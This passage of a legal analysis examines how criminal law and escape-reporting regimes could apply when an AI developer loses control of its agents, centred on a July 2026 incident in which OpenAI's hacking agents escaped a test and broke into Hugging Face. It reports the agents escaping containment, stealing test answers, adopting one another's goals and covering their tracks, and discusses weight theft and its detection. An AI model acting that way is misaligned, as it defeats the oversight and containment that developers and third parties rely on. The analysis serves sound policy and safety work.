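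Sachoulidou worries that developers who fear prosecution might limit a system's ability to learn, which is normally a benefit because it lets the system improve. She also worries that legislators would create too many crimes, although criminal law is supposed to support other regulation, not replace it. She adds that most EU countries do not produce AI systems, so their parliaments may lack the expertise to write the offence. The EU has more expertise but limited power over criminal law. It can set minimum rules for certain serious cross-border crimes, or where punishment is essential to make an existing harmonised policy work, and she thought in 2024 that it was too early to say this of most AI systems. She still favours regulation.

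Her worry about innovation is weaker than it looks, because the proposal lets developers build systems that learn if they also add safeguards. But the whole offence depends on what counts as "sufficient". A developer needs to know that before release, and a court deciding it afterwards will be tempted to say that whatever failed was not enough. The proposal also fits the events of July poorly, because OpenAI had not released its agents and had tried to contain them. A drafter would have to replace "releasing" with wording that covers letting a system escape.

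Italy has since created an offence that resolves one of Sachoulidou's doubts by borrowing the EU's technical definitions. Article 437-bis of its criminal code took effect on 30 September 2026. According to Open's *In vigore il primo articolo del Codice penale sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), it applies to people who design, train, produce or market a "high-risk" AI system, a category taken from the EU's AI Act, without the measures needed to keep it safe and controllable. Those measures include letting a human monitor the system, recognise unexpected behaviour and stop it. Omitting them is a crime only if it endangers life or public or individual safety, but nobody has to be hurt. For example, Open says the offence would not require an accident if the system controlled traffic lights.

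The sentence is one to five years, or two to eight if the omission endangers the security of the state, according to Mondaq's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). Gross negligence is enough for the offence but carries a shorter sentence. The law treats a business that uses a high-risk system more leniently than the people who built it, because the business commits the offence only if it intentionally omits human oversight.

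The wording on danger changed before enactment. The government's explanatory report on the June draft, in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), refers to "concrete danger", while the enacted text, as quoted in Libero's *Scatta il reato di IA insicura* (2026), has only "danger". This may make little difference, since the enabling law itself called for concrete danger, according to the report, and the prosecutor still has to show that the danger resulted from the omission. Piva, in *AI: Failure to implement security measures is a criminal offence*, compares the draft with article 437, an older Italian offence of omitting workplace safety equipment, and expects judges to have considerable discretion over whether the missing measures were adequate.

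Article 437-bis would probably not have covered the Hugging Face incident even if it had been in force and had applied to an American company. High-risk systems are those put to sensitive uses, such as controlling traffic or selecting job applicants, and a general-purpose model undergoing a hacking test is not obviously one of them. The state security provision is more promising for future escapes because it does not require physical danger to anyone. An agent that got into a defence ministry might create the required danger, but the prosecutor would still have to show that the system was high-risk.

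### Objections to punishing a developer that harmed nobody

Critics of endangerment offences often begin by objecting that there are too many of them. Fissell (2014), in *Abstract Risk and the Politics of the Criminal Law*, gives the example of American laws against under-age possession of alcohol, which can punish a mature young person who never drinks from the bottle they are holding and so creates no risk. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, distinguishes people who use AI to commit crimes from people whose lawful work with AI goes wrong. She similarly warns that governments which want to reassure a frightened public may expand criminal law too far when dealing with the second group.

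Italy's justice minister, Carlo Nordio, faced this criticism when he announced the new offence. He answered that it fills gaps in protection that appear with new technology, according to LaPresse's *Intelligenza artificiale, Nordio annuncia un nuovo reato* (2026). This answer is weak, because a gap in criminal law is a problem only if civil penalties, licences and inspections cannot fill it. The limits in the decree are a better answer. Its drafters restricted the crime of carelessness to gross negligence so that it would not cover every departure from fast-changing technical standards. They also left a ban on carrying on business out of the penalties for companies because they thought it disproportionate.

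Defenders of abstract offences usually argue, as Fissell reports, that individuals are bad at judging the risk in their own case. Whether or not that is true of young drinkers, it describes AI developers rather well. OpenAI had experts, money and strong reasons to contain its agents, and they still got out. But a criminal offence could make things worse if it discouraged disclosure. OpenAI's lawyers would have been much more reluctant to let it tell California about its losses of control if each one had been a possible crime. This is a good reason to reserve prison for recklessness and use fines for simpler failures.

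Developers could also appeal to the doctrine of permissible risk, which is well known in German law and the systems it has influenced. Sachoulidou traces the doctrine to technologies such as cars and nuclear power, which remain somewhat dangerous even when everybody is careful. Society allows these technologies because of their benefits, so a person who has taken proper care commits no crime if the remaining risk causes harm. Developers would argue that the same reasoning applies to AI testing.

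The doctrine protects only developers that have taken the best available precautions. Sachoulidou adds that society should reconsider its tolerance if it becomes clear that those precautions don't work. OpenAI's claim that every major AI laboratory has found the same problem can therefore support either side, since it suggests both that OpenAI was no more careless than its competitors and that the industry's usual precautions are not good enough to rely on. Under the Clean Air Act, regulators decide in advance how much danger is acceptable, through standards and permits. Without a similar system for AI, a criminal court would have to decide this during a trial or fall back on the industry's own standards, which Sachoulidou suspects may be written to save the industry money.

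The most basic objection is that punishment should require harm. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and a developer whose agents escaped and did no damage has harmed nobody. But preventing harm often means acting before it happens, and Mill accepted that the state could step in where there was "a definite risk of damage". Ferrante's *Criminalizing Endangerment-A Comment* likewise starts from the idea that societies often criminalize conduct because it causes harm or is likely to. Concrete endangerment offences fit this principle easily, because the prosecutor must prove the risk in the particular case.

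Abstract offences are harder to defend. The drunk driver on an empty road created no definite risk, and the reason for convicting him anyway is practical, since the police could not enforce a law that let millions of drivers each argue about the traffic that night. Only a few companies run large tests of hacking agents, so an inspector could look at each test individually. That weakens the case for a blanket ban, although it assumes the inspector could tell a safe test from a dangerous one, which developers themselves have not always managed.

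Punishing only completed harm also makes a developer's guilt depend on other people's precautions. Suppose two companies run the same careless test, and an agent from each tries to break into a hospital's computers. One hospital has good security and the agent fails, while at the other the agent gets in and a patient dies. The first company took the same risk with people's lives, and avoided killing anyone only because the hospital was well protected. It may still be right to punish the second company more, as most legal systems do when somebody dies.

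## Charging attempt, possession or computer hacking

Attempt and possession offences, like endangerment offences, need no victim. A burglar who is still forcing the window is guilty of attempted burglary, and someone who buys an illegal gun is guilty before firing it. A prosecutor who could not prove that OpenAI had endangered anybody might therefore consider a charge of attempt or conspiracy, or of possessing or supplying something dangerous. The agents also broke into other people's computers, so charges under the hacking statutes are another obvious option.

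### Intending a crime that never happens

Attempt and conspiracy are *inchoate offences*, crimes that a person commits on the way to another crime. An attempt requires a person to intend the main crime and do more than prepare for it, while a conspiracy requires people to agree to commit it. Neither requires harm, and the main crime need not be possible. In R v Shivpuri (1986), the House of Lords upheld the attempt conviction of a man who thought he was handling smuggled heroin but had only a harmless powder.

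Shivpuri intended a crime but endangered nobody, whereas an AI escape may create a real danger that nobody intends. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to hack only machines that the company had set up for the test, and breaking into a computer with its owner's permission is not a crime. If Hugging Face's defences had stopped the agents at the last moment, a human hacker in the agents' position would have been guilty of an attempt, but OpenAI would not, because nobody there was trying to get into Hugging Face.

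The English definition of conspiracy does not fit either. Under the Criminal Law Act 1977, people must agree on a plan that, if carried out as they intend, would involve a crime by at least one of them. OpenAI's staff had planned no such crime, and the agents were not parties to any agreement. American law leads to the same result. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, explains that a conspirator must specifically intend the crime to happen and an accomplice must act with the purpose of seeing it succeed, so knowing that a tool might do harm is not enough.

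A person can sometimes be guilty of an attempt while being only reckless about part of the offence. In an English case from 1993, attackers threw petrol bombs at a car and missed. The Court of Appeal held that they had to intend to damage property, but needed only to be reckless about endangering life. This rule would help prosecute a developer that deliberately sent agents into somebody else's network without caring whether people got hurt, but not one that was trying to contain its agents.

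An English jury may also find that a person intended a result if it was virtually certain and the person knew that. A jury might therefore find that a developer intended a model's next escape if the model had escaped nearly every time and the developer kept running it. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control does not show that escape was virtually certain, because 80 escapes in many thousands of runs would make an escape in any one run unlikely. The prosecutor would also have to show that a break-in, and not just an escape, was virtually certain.

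### Why the agents' goals do not count

The agents seemed to have goals. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that OpenAI's August review described agents that persisted with apparently impossible tasks and adopted one another's goals. They also tried to cover their tracks. If 700 people had broken into a company together in this way, a prosecutor would charge them with conspiracy.

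But only a person can commit a crime, and an AI system is not one. Florida's attorney general acknowledged this when he said of ChatGPT's role in the university shooting that "if that bot were a person" it would face a murder charge, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026). The main American hacking statute defines "person" as an individual, a company, various institutions, or any "legal or other entity", and a prosecutor might argue that an agent is some other entity. A judge would probably read those words as covering only organisations like the ones in the list. Even if the argument succeeded, convicting an agent would not convict the company that ran it.

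Companies have no minds either, so the law attributes to them the mental states of their people. Since New York Central v United States (1909), American federal courts have held companies liable for crimes that employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for the company's benefit. In English law, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, in force since 29 June, makes a company liable for any offence that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority, according to Chambers' *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Slabe points out that both countries' rules require a human with a guilty mind.

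The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would change the rule so that an AI system's conduct counts as the company's if the company controls the system and benefits from what it does. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from a pattern of harmful conduct. Slabe finds the idea elegant but doubts that prosecutors could easily prove such a pattern. He also objects that the company's precautions would not affect its guilt, and he would prefer a new corporate offence.

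A prosecutor could point to OpenAI's losses of control as a pattern of sorts. The harder question under Diamantis's rule would be whether the agents' conduct benefited OpenAI. The agents that stole the answers spoiled OpenAI's test of how well they could hack. The prosecutor would reply that they were doing the job OpenAI gave them, even if badly, and that American courts have convicted companies whose employees broke instructions.

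Courts already deal with harm done by creatures that have aims of their own. In People v Knoller (2007), which Just Security recounts, two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of a California apartment building. In about 30 earlier incidents, the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs, and the owner had ignored advice to muzzle them. Whether she was guilty of murder depended on whether she knew she was endangering life, not on what the dogs wanted. Earlier escapes by a developer's AI systems would likewise be evidence of what its staff knew.

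### Possessing or supplying a dangerous model

Possession offences often require much less proof of what the defendant knew or intended. Under Britain's Firearms Act 1968, a person who has a prohibited weapon can be guilty without realising what it is. In R v Deyemi (2007), the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men who said they had mistaken a stun gun for a torch. The prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the weapon endangered anyone or that the defendant planned to use it.

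English law already has something similar for hacking tools. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, as set out in *Computer misuse offences*, applies to any "article", which includes a program or data in electronic form, so a model's weights should qualify. A person commits the offence in any of these ways:

- making, adapting or supplying an article, intending somebody to commit a hacking offence with it;
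- supplying an article, believing that somebody is likely to commit a hacking offence with it;
- obtaining an article in order to commit a hacking offence, or to supply it for one.

The maximum sentence is two years. The second version should worry a company that publishes a model it knows to be good at hacking. It would not cover the July incident, because OpenAI was testing its models, not supplying them, and wanted only hacking it had permitted. Simply keeping a dangerous model is not an offence under section 3A.

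American prosecutors seem less willing to pursue the makers of general-purpose tools. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets but added that the law is neutral between technologies.

Britain has gone further for AI tools with a single criminal purpose. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make or adapt a thing for creating child sexual abuse images, though the section was not yet in force in July. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* says ministers can permit organisations to possess these generators for purposes such as testing. Parliament also accepted an offence of making "nudification" tools available, according to the House of Commons Library (2026). But the government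 opposed a separate offence of possessing them, saying the other measures already amounted to a ban.

These offences are a poor model for AI that can hack, because the same ability lets an agent break into a network and find the security flaws its owner needs to fix. A legislature would be more likely to copy gun licensing and make it a crime to keep a model with specified abilities without approved isolation. That would be an abstract endangerment offence like those already discussed. It would also have to account for developers often learning what a model can do only by testing it. If the offence began when training finished, a developer could be guilty before it could know that the model had those abilities.

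Possession also implies control, so a possession offence is an awkward fit for loss of control. If an agent copied itself onto a stranger's server, the developer would no longer possess that copy. The stranger would have it but would usually not be guilty, because the law generally requires people to know they have the thing. A possession offence could punish the developer for how it kept the model before the escape, but not for the escape itself.

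### The chatbot offences that the Lords approved

The House of Lords, the upper chamber of the UK Parliament, voted for much broader AI offences on 18 March 2026. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer who campaigns on online safety, had proposed them as amendments to the Crime and Policing Bill. The vote was 203 to 148, according to de Wolfe's *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*. Kidron relied on research by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, which found that eight of the ten chatbots it tested would help someone planning an attack, for example with tactics or possible targets.

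The amendments, as printed in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill*, would have made it an offence to create, supply or make available a chatbot that produced content promoting terrorism, threatening national security or encouraging activity that threatened public safety. They would also have criminalised supplying a chatbot without assessing the risk of such content, or releasing one publicly without acting on a risk the provider had identified. A second group of offences covered other illegal content and content harmful to children. The maximum sentence was five years, and directors who consented to or connived in an offence would also have been guilty.

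The offence of skipping the risk assessment is the most interesting for loss of control, because the chatbot did not have to produce anything harmful. The prosecutor did not have to prove fault for the main offence, but a company could escape conviction by proving that it had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister, objected that the offences would criminalise people "without requiring intent or knowledge". That is a fair criticism of the main offence, since users can sometimes trick a well-designed chatbot into saying something harmful, and five years is a long sentence for a crime without fault. It is weaker against the duty to assess risk, which any company can perform.

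Lord Hanson also said that the offences would apply only to companies based in the UK. The government preferred to give ministers power to use regulations to amend the Online Safety Act, which governs internet services. *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms* (Yan, 2026) reports criticism that this would give Parliament only a yes-or-no vote on the new rules.

The House of Commons rejected the amendments in April and replaced them with a duty on the government to report by 31 December 2026 on its progress towards regulations. Kidron called this "process not action", according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026), and asked the Lords to insist on the offences. The Lords refused on 16 April by 121 votes to 115, according to the division list in UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026). The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law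 on 29 April without the offences. RPC's June article still describes them as awaiting a decision in the Commons, so drafters should be careful with commentary from that summer.

Even if the amendments had passed, they would have done little about escapes, because they dealt with what chatbots say. Two of their provisions would also cause problems in a loss-of-control law. One was a defence for companies testing a product to make sure it complied with the law or official guidance. The test did not have to be contained, so a developer might have relied on the defence after its agents escaped. The other let a court make orders against a chatbot's provider if there was a serious and imminent risk of serious harm, much like the English injunction against future harm. But the amendment defined the provider of a machine-run chatbot as whoever *controls* the machine, so if an agent had copied itself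 onto a rented server, the order might have been directed at the server's owner instead of the developer.

### The existing hacking statutes

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking statute, protects any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, which in practice includes almost any computer on the internet. Govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* contains its text. The equivalent British offences are in the Computer Misuse Act (CMA). The table gives the maximum sentence for a first offence.

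| Offence | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA (a)(2) | Access without authorisation that obtains information | Intends the access | 1 year, or 5 if done for commercial gain or another crime, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that causes damage | Knows of the sending and intends the damage | 10 years, or life if it recklessly causes a death |
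| CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Access without authorisation that causes damage | Intends the access and is reckless about the damage | 5 years |
| CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Access without authorisation that causes damage and loss | Intends the access | 1 year |
| CMA section 1 | Making a computer do something in order to get unauthorised access | Intends the access and knows it is unauthorised | 2 years |
| CMA section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about impairing a computer or data | 10 years |
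| CMA section 3ZA | An unauthorised act that causes serious damage or creates a significant risk of it | Knows it is unauthorised, and intends or is reckless about the damage | 14 years, or life for the gravest risks |

The ten-year and five-year maximum sentences for damage under the CFAA depend on further harm, such as losses of $5,000 or a threat to public safety. Hugging Face's costs would probably qualify, since "loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to a break-in.

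On the July facts, the agents clearly obtained information from a protected computer without authorisation, but a prosecution of OpenAI would fail because nobody there intended that access. Section (a)(5)(C) of the CFAA requires no fault about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Section (a)(5)(A) fits a developer's conduct better, because a company that starts a hacking agent arguably *causes* it to send commands. But the company must also intend damage, which OpenAI did not. Attempt and conspiracy under the CFAA require intention too.

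Victims can sue under the CFAA within two years, but they must prove a violation. They cannot use the statute to sue over negligently designed software, so a claim that OpenAI had built its test environment badly would have to rely on other law. The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act would change this.

Section 3ZA of the British Act comes closest to an offence of losing control of an AI system, because it covers acts that create a significant risk of serious damage, even if no damage occurs. The prosecutor must prove four things.

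1. **An unauthorised act.** OpenAI was entitled to run software on its own machines, but the agents were not entitled to enter Hugging Face's. Under the section, doing an act includes causing one, so the prosecutor would say that OpenAI caused the break-in.
2. **Knowledge that the act was unauthorised.** The person must know this at the time of the act. OpenAI's staff did not know that the agents would enter Hugging Face's systems, so the prosecution would fail here.
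3. **Serious damage of a listed kind, or a significant risk of it.** The list covers the environment, the economy, national security and human welfare, which includes death, injury and disruption of services such as energy, transport and health. Stolen test answers would not qualify, so the prosecutor would have to prove a risk of something much worse.
4. **Intention or recklessness about that damage.** The warning signs before July might help to prove recklessness.

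A disaster would not help the prosecutor prove knowledge. If an escaped agent shut down a hospital's computers, the damage would be serious and the developer might have been reckless about it, but the developer would still not have known that its agent would enter the hospital's network. The section requires knowledge for a good reason. A person whose laptop has a virus may unwittingly cause an attack on a power company, and should not go to prison for 14 years for it. A drafter who wanted to cover developers could require recklessness about whether the AI system would do something unauthorised, which would still protect the laptop's owner.

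A developer might become guilty of hacking once it discovered its agents inside somebody else's systems and left them running, since it would then know that the access was unauthorised. This follows the reasoning in R v Miller (1983), in which a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had started the danger by accident and then knowingly left it to spread. No case seems to have applied Miller to an AI system. If OpenAI learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, after the attack was over, it had nothing left to stop. If its own security team recognised the break-in while the agents were still at work, a prosecutor would want to know how long it took to shut them down.

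## Laws under which an escape alone triggers duties

A developer that finds its agents inside another company's systems might commit a crime by leaving them running, but the hacking statutes do not require it to tell anyone. By contrast, people who keep dangerous pathogens, genetically modified organisms, toxic chemicals or radioactive material must report an escape whether or not it has hurt anybody, because a legislature or regulator has already decided that these things are dangerous.

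### Four reporting regimes

| Regime | Hazard | Event | Threshold | First report due | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US select-agent rules | Listed pathogens and toxins | Theft, loss or release | No minimum quantity in the reporting rule | Immediately on discovery | Civil fines of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation; loss of registration |
| EU and UK contained-use rules | Genetically modified organisms | "Accident", meaning an unintended release | A significant release that could endanger health or the environment | Immediately | Each EU country sets its own; in the UK, up to two years in prison and an unlimited fine |
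| US Superfund statute | About 800 listed substances | Release into the environment | A set quantity in 24 hours, one pound by default | Immediately on knowledge | Up to three years in prison, or five for a repeat offence |
| US radioactive material rules | Material held under licence | Loss, theft or loss of control | Multiples of a listed quantity, or a possible dose | From immediately to 30 days | Civil fines of up to $100,000 per violation per day; up to two years in prison if wilful |

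Inflation adjustments have raised the American civil fines since Congress set them.

American law calls the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as the Ebola virus and ricin, *select agents*. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2017), a laboratory that keeps one must register, appoint a responsible official, accept inspections and follow special rules for restricted experiments. The Code's *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires the laboratory to report a release, and to report a theft or loss even if it has since recovered the material. A release happens when a worker is exposed or the agent gets past the *primary barriers* of the containment area, such as a sealed cabinet, so a spill on the laboratory floor can be a release even if nothing leaves the building.

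The laboratory has to estimate how much escaped and for how long, and explain where it went, how many people it may have exposed and how staff responded. It must also submit a written form within seven days. According to HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, a laboratory should report even if it is unsure whether anything escaped. A similar rule for AI would have given OpenAI's security team a reason to call a regulator in July 2026 as soon as it saw odd activity, before anybody recognised a break-in. The rule would also produce false alarms, but a telephone call takes little effort.

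The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) covers any *contained use* of genetically modified micro-organisms, meaning work in which barriers limit their contact with people and the environment. The user must place each activity in one of four risk classes. After an accident, the user must tell the authorities what happened, which organisms were involved and how much of them, and provide the information needed to assess the effects. Because the directive does not rely on a list of dangerous species, it also covers organisms that nobody had made when it was written. That would suit AI, where new models appear just as unpredictably. A weakness is that only a "significant" release counts as an accident, and the user is the first to judge whether its own release meets that test. Governments must also report accidents to the European Commission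 and consult neighbouring countries about emergency plans, and an AI agent can reach a neighbouring country much faster than a microbe can.

The American Superfund statute of 1980 covers hazardous waste sites and chemical spills. EPA's *Hazardous Substance Designations and Release Notifications* explains that the statute's definition of a release includes "escaping", and that the person in charge of a factory or ship must report a large enough release even if the substance is still on the company's own land. A separate statute requires a report to state and local authorities only when people outside the site could be exposed. The same distinction would be useful for AI, because an agent that leaves its test environment but stays on the developer's network concerns a regulator, while one that reaches the internet also concerns everybody connected to it.

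The U.S. Code (2018) sets the reportable quantity at one pound until the regulator chooses another figure for the substance. Companies therefore cannot ignore a newly listed substance while they wait for that figure. The default can also cover too much, so in 2018 Congress exempted the fumes from animal waste on farms. Companies do not have to report releases that a federal permit allows, and may report a steady, continuous release once a year. Annual reporting would reduce the paperwork for an AI developer with many minor escapes, but only if the escapes were similar.

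Superfund's reporting section makes it a crime to fail to report a release or to lie about it, but the release itself is not an offence under that section. A prosecutor cannot use the report, or anything learned from it, against the person who made it, except to prove that they lied. This partly answers the worry that developers will hide escapes if they fear prosecution, but it might protect AI developers too well. After a chemical spill, investigators can test the soil and the river. Most of the evidence about an AI escape is in the developer's own logs, so a prosecutor might struggle to show that the evidence did not come from the report. Superfund also lets the government act on a substantial threat of a release and recover the cost from the site's owner without proving negligence.

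American rules on radioactive material have used the phrase "loss of control" since 1991. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports of theft or loss of licensed material*, the keeper must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission immediately after losing at least 1,000 times the listed quantity, if people outside the restricted area could be exposed. For caesium-137 the listed quantity is 10 microcuries, so the duty to telephone immediately starts at 10 millicuries. If more than ten times the listed quantity is still missing after 30 days, the keeper must report that too. The rules are stricter for the materials of nuclear weapons. Under the Code's *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production*, anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium or certain kinds of uranium must report a loss, theft or attempted theft within one hour.

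The 24-hour reporting rule uses the phrase "loss of control". It covers an event that may have caused, or threatens to cause, a dose above 5 rems in a day, which is the yearly limit for a radiation worker. It also covers a release that would have given somebody more than a year's permitted intake if they had been there for 24 hours, even if nobody was. The rule can define a danger without a victim because scientists can calculate the dose from the amount of material and the time. Nobody can calculate nearly as reliably what an escaped AI agent would have done in 24 hours on a network it never reached.

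### The foot-and-mouth leak at Pirbright

In August 2007, cattle on a farm near Pirbright in Surrey caught foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads quickly among livestock and had devastated British farming in 2001. The Institute for Animal Health, a government-funded laboratory, and Merial, a private vaccine maker, shared a site nearby and were the only two organisations in the UK authorised to work with the live virus. The environment department, Defra, licensed and inspected both. Spratt (2007) reports in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* that Defra also paid for about 65% of the Institute's work at Pirbright, and warns that people could see this as a conflict of interest.

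The virus most likely escaped through the drains. The Institute and Merial both disinfected their waste and sent it along old pipes to a shared treatment plant, which disinfected it again. Merial had recently grown 12,000 litres of the virus, and its site director agreed that some of it probably survived the company's treatment. The Institute's safety officer apparently did not know this. Defra's inspectors counted the pipes as part of the containment, but the pipes very probably leaked. For several years, the Institute, Merial and Defra had discussed replacing them but had not found the money. Spratt thought virus had probably leaked into the soil and that contractors' vehicles had carried it to the farm, though he could not prove it.

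Pirbright had licensed keepers, a listed virus and a boundary, at least on paper. But nobody there noticed the virus escape, and the first sign was infected cattle, so a duty to report escapes could not have taken effect in time.

The shared drains also prevented a prosecution. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from the Institute's at six, which was too close to identify the source. Surrey County Council considered prosecuting the laboratories for letting the virus escape in breach of their licences, but could not prove which had done it. A conviction would have brought a fine of up to £5,000 or up to six months in prison, according to Farmers Weekly's *No prosecutions over foot-and-mouth outbreak*. The virus infected eight farms, and FarmingUK's *CLA says Pirbright decision disrespects rural economy* puts the industry's losses at an estimated £100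 million.

Fourteen farmers sued the two laboratories and Defra in negligence and nuisance and under Rylands v Fletcher. They wanted £1.5 million, according to The Cattle Site's *Settlement Won in Foot-and-mouth Case*. Officials had slaughtered the animals of seven of the farmers, and the laboratories paid those seven in full without admitting liability. The laboratories' lawyers had explained that each defendant thought any liability belonged to one of the others, according to Tugendhat's (2009) judgment on legal costs, *D Pride & Partners v Institute for Animal Health & Ors*. The seven farmers had refused an earlier offer because it included no admission, so the judge made them pay the laboratories' later legal costs.

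The other seven farmers recovered nothing. Their animals were healthy, but they could not sell them because the government had restricted the movement and export of livestock all over Britain. The judge, Tugendhat, dismissed their claims without a trial, even on the assumption that the laboratories had been negligent. He then ordered interim payments totalling £820,000 towards the defendants' costs. Old Square Chambers' *D Pride & Partners (a firm) & ors* (2009), a summary from the Institute's barristers, explains that the government's restrictions had caused the losses and the virus had not infected the animals, so these farmers were no better placed than the auctioneers in Weller. A business that lost money because a regulator shut down an online platform after an AI escape would probably be in the same position.

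If two AI developers hired the same outside company to test their agents, it could be hard to tell whose agent had escaped, as with the drains. Agents leave more detailed traces than a virus does, but those traces would identify the right developer only if the testing company kept each client's systems and records separate.

Prosecutors had more success at Pirbright in 2014, over experiments from which no virus is known to have escaped. By then the Health and Safety Executive had taken over inspection from Defra, and the Institute had become the Pirbright Institute. During two experiments on how the disease spreads between cattle, staff had overridden the automatic ventilation controls, and the air pressure that helped to contain the virus had gone outside its limits. *Pascal Bates prosecutes Pirbright Institute for foot and mouth disease controls failures* (6 Pump Court, 2014) reports that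 the Institute pleaded guilty to eight breaches of its licence and paid over £72,000 in fines and costs. The prosecutor could rely on poor risk assessments and incorrect air pressure, and did not have to trace a virus to anyone. However, the Pirbright Institute says that it reported the breaches itself, and a laboratory that concealed them might have avoided prosecution.

### The accident that was not extraordinary

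Pirbright's regime failed because nobody detected the escape or could prove where it came from. The American law on nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act, has a threshold so high that the country's worst commercial reactor accident did not reach it. Reactor operators give up their defences only after an *extraordinary nuclear occurrence*. Congress added this rule in 1966 and left the Atomic Energy Commission to decide whether an accident qualifies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over that decision when it became the regulator in 1975.

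The Commission's regulations set two tests, and an accident must meet both. The first, on the release, is met, for example, if someone outside the site could have received a whole-body dose above 20 rems. The second, on damage, is met if five people outside the site die or go to hospital within 30 days with radiation injuries, or if the damage there reaches $5 million in total. Separate figures apply to heavy losses to one person and smaller losses to many. The second test makes the definition a harm trigger rather than an event trigger, even though the definition's wording begins with an escape from the "intended place of confinement".

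On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away for more than two hours. The operators did not realise, partly because a light on their panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. About half of the core melted, though engineers took years to discover how much. The building around the reactor held, and the Commission estimated that nobody outside the site received more than 0.1 rem, a two-hundredth of the whole-body threshold. In 1980 it decided that the accident was not an extraordinary nuclear occurrence.

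That decision was correct under the regulations, and it had little practical effect. Insurers paid families who had left their homes, and paid $25 million to settle claims for economic losses and create a public health fund. Some 2,000 people later claimed that radiation had made them ill. Their cases failed because they lacked evidence that they had received harmful doses, which they would have needed even if the accident had been classed as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. A high threshold is reasonable when crossing it strips a company of its defences. The threshold for reporting an accident should be lower, because regulators most need to hear about accidents that nearly become disasters. The plant's staff did not contact the Commission until more than three hours after the accident began. In 1980 the Commission began to require plants to report an emergency within an hour of declaring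 it, even if no radiation had escaped.

The American state statutes on advanced AI, with their thresholds of deaths and a billion dollars, resemble the extraordinary nuclear occurrence more than the one-hour telephone rule. But a drafter cannot copy the one-hour rule, or any of the release rules, unchanged, because these laws rest on four assumptions. A keeper, usually licensed, must make the report. Everybody agrees when something has crossed the boundary. The dangerous thing is on a list or in a defined class. Somebody can find out that it has escaped. How many of these assumptions hold for a frontier AI model depends on whether its weights have been copied or its agents have gone beyond what they were authorised to do.

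### When somebody copies the weights

If a thief, or the model itself, copies the weights to a machine outside the developer's control, the event is much like the theft of a pathogen. A developer should know which of its machines are meant to hold the weight files, so a rule could treat those machines as the boundary. A copy on any other machine would have escaped, whatever it did there.

The list is harder to write. If a regulator listed models by name, a new model would be missing on the day its training finished, when a thief might want it most. A threshold based on the computing power used in training would work like Superfund's one-pound default, covering every large model until someone decided otherwise. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger, because a newer model can match an older one that used far more of it in training. The wording would also have to cover altered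 copies, because changing one number in a model's file changes its digital fingerprint but leaves the model just as capable.

Superfund counts what a company releases in 24 hours, and an AI rule that copied this could miss a slow theft of model weights. One terabyte of weights, for example, would take about 22 hours to copy out at 100 megabits per second, but about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. At the slower speed, only about 1% of the file would leave each day, so the theft would never reach a threshold of, say, a tenth of the file in 24 hours. The rule would have to add up everything that had left since the theft began.

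The biggest difference from the older hazards is that the theft of AI weights is harder to detect. When somebody steals a radioactive source, it is missing from the keeper's stock. The Code of Federal Regulations requires keepers of the sources on a national register to report each transfer by the end of the next working day and to check their stock against the register every January. The same check would not reveal a theft of AI weights, because the thief takes a copy and the original is still there. The developer has to notice the copying as it happens, by watching the traffic leaving its network, or hear about the theft when the copy turns up somewhere. It can also never be sure that it has recovered every copy, since the thief may have made others.

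The keeper of an AI model is easy to identify but usually has no licence. California, New York and Illinois do not require one to develop a frontier model. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of the most powerful general-purpose models, which gives officials a list of keepers but no licence to withdraw. If a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the model has no keeper, and a duty based on escape would not apply.

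### When agents exceed their authority

An agent can exceed its authority without its weights moving, and according to published accounts that is what happened in July 2026. Whether there was a boundary to cross depends on what the agent was for. Agents in a test environment are not supposed to reach the internet, so any unapproved connection is a release. An agent that manages somebody's email and bookings is meant to deal with the outside world, so its limits are permissions, which people often give in ordinary language. If a user asks an agent to tidy a shared folder and it deletes a colleague's files with the user's own password, no technical barrier has failed, and whether anybody has lost control depends on what the user meant.

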